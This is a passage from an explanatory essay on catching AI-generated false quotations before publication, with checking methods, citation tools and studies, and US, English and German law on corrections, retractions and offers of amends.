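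The *Böll* judges' claim that accurate quotation is easy fits Böll's case better than many others, because the disputed words concerned a speech and a magazine article that the commentator could have reread. A reporter who interviewed someone in a noisy café may have only a few scribbled lines. If speakers could sue whenever a quotation differed from their memory, cautious editors might print only quotations they had on tape, and people who refuse to be recorded would be quoted less often.

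German law reduces this risk by making the person quoted prove that they did not say the words. That helps reporters who can describe a real conversation, but it makes the right more useful to people like Poilievre, whose speeches are on video, than to a private person quoted from a phone call.

A right based on someone's own view of themselves does not let them suppress real quotations or criticism. In *Böll*, the Federal Constitutional Court objected to how the commentator had presented Böll's words, but had no constitutional objection to his opinions as such. The right can still sound dangerously broad, because an editor can't know in advance whether the mayor would mind seeming grateful, and a minister who regrets a real remark may be tempted to deny it.

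There is little evidence on whether such rules chill reporting. An editorial note accompanying an English translation of the Soraya ruling says German privacy law has not caused a flood of litigation or any real restriction of speech. The note gives no figures, and it was written to persuade English lawyers to borrow from Germany. It quotes the British judge Lord Wilberforce, who admired the German approach for avoiding "the brutal simplicity of the First Amendment". The U.S. Supreme Court, by contrast, regarded even a compulsory right of reply as an interference with press freedom, as Kübler points out.

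The worry about notes and memory is much weaker when the words came from a chatbot, because the reporter has no notes or memory of the conversation. A duty to correct the quotation would be a small burden on an honest newsroom, and the reporter could have avoided the problem by paraphrasing a source they had read. Requiring damages for every harmless slip would be harder to justify, and German courts do not do so.

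## How can a false quotation be caught before publication, and what does a correction change afterwards?

Playing the linked video would have exposed the false Poilievre quotation in the New York Times, and searching Scott Shambaugh's blog post would have exposed those in Ars Technica. Neither check takes long, but a newsroom has to check every quotation, including those that look fine.

### Checking by hand

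A reporter or editor can check a quotation in five steps:

1. Keep the source. Save the recording, transcript or web page before using an AI tool on it, because pages change and a long chat may end up containing only a summary. If software made the transcript, treat the recording as the source.
2. Find the quotation in the source. Search for two or three unusual words, since a search for the whole sentence will fail if one word has changed. Then compare the two versions word by word.
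3. Read or listen to what comes before and after. The speaker may have been joking, playing a role, quoting someone else or about to add a condition.
4. Confirm the speaker and the occasion. Look the person up somewhere other than in the tool's answer, and check that they spoke at the event the article names.
5. If there is no recording or text, read the quotation back to the speaker.

The third step would have shown ABC that Frederick Price was playing a character when he boasted of his mansion. The fourth step would have revealed Berlingske's missing professors.

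Reading a quotation back to the speaker is the weakest check, because some of the people misquoted in Wyoming thought the invented words sounded like their own. A reporter should first ask what the speaker remembers saying, and when. Speakers may also want to take back something they did say, so the reporter should make clear that the check is only for accuracy.

If the words came from a chatbot and the reporter never heard the original conversation, reading them back to the supposed speaker doesn't establish that the person said them. A mayor who replies "yes, I'd stand by that" has made a new statement to the reporter. The article can quote her as saying so that day, but not as having said it at last month's council meeting.

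### An automatic check and its limits

A program can do most of the second step if the newsroom has the source as text. It first removes differences that don't matter, such as capitalization, line breaks and curly or straight quotation marks, then searches the source for the quotation as an unbroken run of text. The interview study *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* used a similar check, and all 59 quotations that human experts had picked out of the transcripts passed. That suggests it is reasonable to require an exact match.

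If there is no exact match, the program looks for the closest passage. One way is to count the fewest words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other:

similarity = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the longer version)

Suppose the charity's treasurer says on tape, "We did not know the accounts were late," and the newspaper leaves out "not". The printed sentence means the opposite of what she said, but the program still scores it as 87.5% similar, because it is one edit away from an original of eight words (1 − 1/8).

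Her earlier sentence was "We filed late because the software failed, and I should have caught it." The chatbot changed it to "A software fault caused the delay, and I ought to have spotted it." The meaning is nearly the same, but the similarity is only about 31%, because turning one 13-word sentence into the other takes nine edits. A newsroom that automatically approved anything above 85% would therefore print the reversal and block this fair paraphrase. The score is useful for finding the right passage in a long transcript, but a person has to read both versions.

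Even the first stage can miss a serious error if the program ignores punctuation, because it will treat "The mayor said the contractor is a thief" and "The mayor, said the contractor, is a thief" as identical.

Checking for an exact match also produces many false alarms. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of citations in veterinary medicine, only 42% of the source excerpts that the model Mistral Small 4 supplied matched exactly. Most of the unmatched excerpts across the models tested differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases. A newspaper can ignore differences in formatting, but it wants to catch paraphrases inside quotation marks, even faithful ones.

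Asking a second chatbot whether a quotation is right is less reliable than using a program to search the source for it. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, researchers took legal citations and changed the page to a different one from the same case. GPT-5 caught only 55.5% of these errors and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the correct citations. It seems to have missed errors because the wrong page was usually on the right topic. Most of the altered citations included a quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time, which a plain text search would have shown immediately.

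Text search can also miss some misleading quotations. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program has to search for each part separately, and both halves of the BBC's edit of Donald Trump's speech would have passed. The program could report how far apart the parts are, and a gap of nearly 55 minutes would make most editors look again. But it wouldn't flag "We will have to shut it in March", because those words appear as an unbroken passage in the mayor's speech.

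### Tools that return exact passages

Some commercial AI tools can also copy quotations instead of generating them, a pattern Willison discusses under the name "Deterministic Quoting". Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes one version, a feature of its Claude models. The software divides a document into sentences. The model marks which sentences support each part of its answer, and the software attaches their text and location, such as a page number for a PDF.

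An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation said that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover the text around the citations, which the model still writes in its usual way. It therefore doesn't protect a reporter who copies a sentence from the answer instead of from the attached passage. The current documentation also warns that an answer may not include a citation for every item, and that the feature can't cite scanned PDFs with no extractable text. For transcripts, it recommends a separate format in which the user decides where each passage begins and ends, so a newsroom could keep every answer in an interview together with its question.

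The tool can't check whether the transcript is accurate or whether the passage supports what the reporter writes beside it. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 401 cases in which Claude Opus 5's exact quotations did not fully support its claims. In 347 of them, the claim added information that was not in the quotation. For example, the model wrote that a pregnant patient should start taking aspirin at 12 weeks, but its quotation recommended aspirin without saying when to start. In another 40, the claim stated a recommendation more strongly than the quotation did.

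Most of the models improved when the researchers told them that quotations had to support every point, but a gap remained. An editor should therefore read the sentence introducing a quotation as carefully as the quotation itself.

### Retraction laws in the United States

If a defamatory quotation is published, a quick correction can greatly reduce what an American publisher has to pay. When Texas passed a retraction law in 2013, 31 other states already had one, according to *Texas Adopts the Defamation Mitigation Act* (Prather, 2013).

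California's Civil Code section 48a gives a misquoted person 20 days after learning of the article to send the publisher a written demand that identifies the false statements. The publisher then has three weeks to run a correction about as conspicuously as the original. If it does, the person can recover only financial losses they can prove ("special damages"), and nothing for loss of reputation, shame or hurt feelings. The same limit on damages applies if the person misses the 20-day deadline, even if the publisher never corrects anything. The law covers outlets that publish news at least once a week, in print or online.

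A prompt correction could matter more than anything else in the case of the treasurer misquoted as saying "I hid the accounts". She could still claim her lost salary if the charity dismissed her because of the article. But if she kept her job and many people in town stopped speaking to her, she would have almost nothing to claim.

A publisher that ignores a valid demand for a correction faces the full range of damages. These include exemplary (punitive) damages if the plaintiff proves "actual malice". In California's statute, that phrase means hatred or ill will, unlike in the constitutional test from *Sullivan*, and a good-faith belief that the statement is true is not actual malice. A newspaper that sincerely trusted its chatbot would probably escape exemplary damages under this law.

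North Dakota's *Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act* follows a 1993 model act from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt. The act applies to all publications, not just the news. A person can pursue a defamation claim only if they have asked for a correction or the publisher has already made one. The publisher can ask for evidence that the statement is false, and a person who unreasonably withholds it may recover only economic loss. After the deadline for a correction, the publisher can still offer, at any point before trial, to publish one and pay the person's legal expenses so far.

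Washington State's *Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act* (2013) gives publishers less time to make a correction. A correction under the Act rules out damages for harm to reputation, but not other damages. The Act also requires the correction to be an equally prominent part of the online article.

| | Deadline for the person misquoted | Deadline for the publisher | Effect of a proper correction |
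|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | 20 days after learning of the article | Three weeks after the demand | Provable financial losses only |
| **North Dakota** | 90 days after learning of it, or economic loss only | 45 days after the request, or 25 days after receiving evidence of falsity, whichever is later | Provable economic loss only |
| **Washington State** | The ordinary time limit for suing | 30 days after the request or the evidence, whichever is later | No damages for reputation and no presumed damages |

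The publishers' deadlines start with a request, so they are generous by newsroom standards. The Times corrected the Poilievre quotation 17 days after publishing it, which would have met all three deadlines.

One provision of the model act fits false quotations badly. If the defamatory statement is attributed to another person, the publisher can correct it by saying that it does not assert that the statement is true. That works when a newspaper has accurately quoted a neighbour calling the treasurer a thief. But if the newspaper has published a fabricated confession by the treasurer, a correction saying "we do not suggest that the accounts were hidden" would leave readers believing she had said they were. A court should require the newspaper to say that she never spoke the words, because its false statement was that she did.

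### The offer of amends in England

English law gives publishers a similar incentive through the offer of amends, in sections 2 to 4 of the *Defamation Act 1996*. The publisher offers in writing to publish a suitable correction and apology, and to pay compensation and costs. It has to make the offer before it serves a defence. If the claimant accepts, she can't carry on suing that publisher. If the two sides can't agree on compensation, a judge sets it.

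A claimant who refuses the offer takes a big risk, because it becomes a defence unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the words referred to her and were both false and defamatory. In *Nail v News Group Newspapers Ltd & Ors* (2004), Lord Justice May noted in the Court of Appeal that an earlier decision had interpreted "reason to believe" as recklessness. English law would not normally require the treasurer to prove that the newspaper was even careless, but if she rejected a proper offer, she would have to prove that it was reckless. A newspaper that had sincerely trusted a chatbot would probably have this defence, provided it gave up its others.

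The offer also reduces compensation. In *Nail*, the News of the World had published false stories about the sex life and behaviour of the actor Jimmy Nail. The trial judge, Mr Justice Eady, started from £45,000 for the article and halved that sum because the newspaper had apologised and made the offer. He reasoned that a claimant who accepts an offer knows from then on that he has effectively won. Nail argued that the reduction penalised him for being conciliatory, but the Court of Appeal upheld the award.

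A 50% discount on damages is not automatic. New Law Journal's *Libel & slander* (2017) reports a discount of only 10% for a politician who had done nothing to repair the harm after the claimants accepted her offer. The publisher in *Bowman v MGN Ltd*, which had taken the article down within hours, got 50% even though it had been unhelpful and had given its apology less prominence than the original story.

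A badly written correction can make things worse, as in the case Groppo (2020) describes in *Case Law, Gilham v MGN*. The Sunday Mirror and the website Kent Live had reported that a regulator found a primary school teacher guilty of misconduct, when it had cleared him. The Mirror took its article down and apologised within days. Kent Live admitted a "serious error", but instead of apologising it rewrote its article and added a new false claim, that the teacher might be banned from the classroom. Six months later the publishers printed further apologies, which the teacher had already told them were inadequate. The judge called these "grudging, unsuitable and insufficient". He started with damages of £85,000, reduced them to £72,000 for the early apologies and other mitigating factors, and finally awarded £49,000. Groppo puts the last discount at about 20%, but the figures give nearly a third.

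A 2026 case resembles the treasurer's. The Daily Mail had run a first-person confession under the byline "by Anna Melton", and a former journalist of that name sued. Her solicitors relied on the Artemus Jones principle, according to Edwards Duthie Shamash's *Libel Victory Against the Daily Mail*. The principle, named after a barrister who sued over a newspaper sketch in 1908, is that a publisher can defame a real person without meaning to refer to them. Cochrane (2026), in *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century*, says the publisher's in-house lawyers dismissed her detailed letter of claim. After she sued, the publisher hired outside lawyers and made an offer of amends. It permanently removed the article, apologised online and in print, and agreed to pay substantial damages and her costs. Making an offer in response to the first letter would presumably have cost less.

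A quick correction doesn't remove liability altogether. *Statement on the Douglas Murray defamation case* (Malik, 2025) describes an error about the writer Douglas Murray in Malik's column for the Observer. Malik noticed it the same night and rewrote the opening before the column went online, but it was too late to change the print edition. The newspaper corrected the error in the next issue. Murray still obtained a settlement and an apology, although the judge noted the "prompt steps" that limited the damage.

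### Should the correction mention AI?

Compare two notes about the treasurer:

- "An earlier version of this article contained an inaccurate quotation."
- "An earlier version of this article falsely quoted the charity's treasurer as admitting that she hid the accounts. She did not say this. The quotation came from an AI tool, and we did not check it."

The first correction would probably not limit damages under the model act, which requires a correction to refer to the statement and correct it. A reader could also think that she had confessed in slightly different words. The second correction does everything the act requires in its first two sentences, but its third sentence creates the legal risk.

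A correction that says "We did not check it" comes close to admitting negligence, which a private person suing for defamation in the United States has to prove. But the treasurer's lawyers would ask for the chat log anyway, and it would probably show that nobody checked the quotation. In North Dakota, they could not use the correction to prove fault, because the act allows it in evidence only to reduce damages. Washington's version of the act leaves that section out.

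If a mayor or another public figure sued, the third sentence might help the newspaper, since a reporter who trusted a tool did not knowingly invent anything. It also gives readers a reason to believe the correction. An honest explanation seems worth the risk, as long as the newspaper is sure of its facts. However, the newsroom will find it harder to claim ignorance the next time.

UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) found no British judgment on AI-generated libel by November 2025. Fault matters less in Britain, and denying AI use may not help a publisher much. The Daily Telegraph ran an article, illustrated with stock photographs, about a family whose details it later could not verify. According to IPSO, the newspaper told a complainant that AI had not created the story, but still had to accept that it had not taken due care.

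A note that blames the reporter carries a different risk, because saying that someone lacks professional care can be defamatory. It is safer to write "We did not check it" than to name the person who should have. In *Burleigh v Telegraph* (2020), a journalist sued in the High Court over the Telegraph's published apology for her article. RPC's *Take 10 #3* (2020) reports that Mr Justice Nicklin decided the apology did not defame her.

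### Copies that stay wrong

A newspaper can correct an article on its own website in minutes, but not the copies on other sites. Under the model act, one publisher's correction does not protect a republisher. In England, accepting an offer of amends from one publisher does not affect claims against the others. The treasurer would therefore have to write to the second newspaper and the aggregator as well. The first newspaper could help by sending the correction to everyone it had supplied with the article.

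An uncorrected story can be repeated years later, as Nail's case shows. In 2002 the News of the World published stories about him, most of them taken from a 1998 biography that he had read and decided not to sue over. The newspaper sold about four million copies. When Nail did sue over the book, a one-year time limit meant that he could claim for only 119 of some 4,500 copies. The publisher apologised on its website, where few of the book's readers were likely to look, but it could do little else.

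Corrections also seem to be shared much less than the original stories, though the evidence is thin. In October 2020, the Mail on Sunday and MailOnline published false claims about the Duke of Sussex and the Royal Marines. The articles stayed online for a month after he complained. Inforrm (2021) reports that people shared the online apology nine times, compared with 1,000 times for the original. This was one celebrity's settled case, and the apology appeared under a general "Corrections and Clarifications" heading with no headline of its own. The figures also don't show how many people read either version.

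Some lawmakers think a correction is not enough while the article is still online. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 752* (2025) proposed requiring publishers to also remove the article from their websites to limit damages. This would stop new readers from finding the false quotation there, but it would also remove the page that explains it was false, and copies on other sites would stay up.

A chatbot may repeat a false quotation after the newspaper has corrected it, either because its model was trained on the original article or because it finds an old copy on another site. No study seems to have measured how often this happens. The person misquoted can complain to the chatbot's maker, and if the maker does nothing, a specific complaint may help to prove fault.

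A newspaper can word its correction to allow for software that retrieves individual sentences from a page. Such software might retrieve "The treasurer said, 'I hid the accounts'" without the next sentence, which says that she did not say this. It is safer to put the denial and the quotation in the same sentence: "The treasurer did not say 'I hid the accounts', as this article originally reported."
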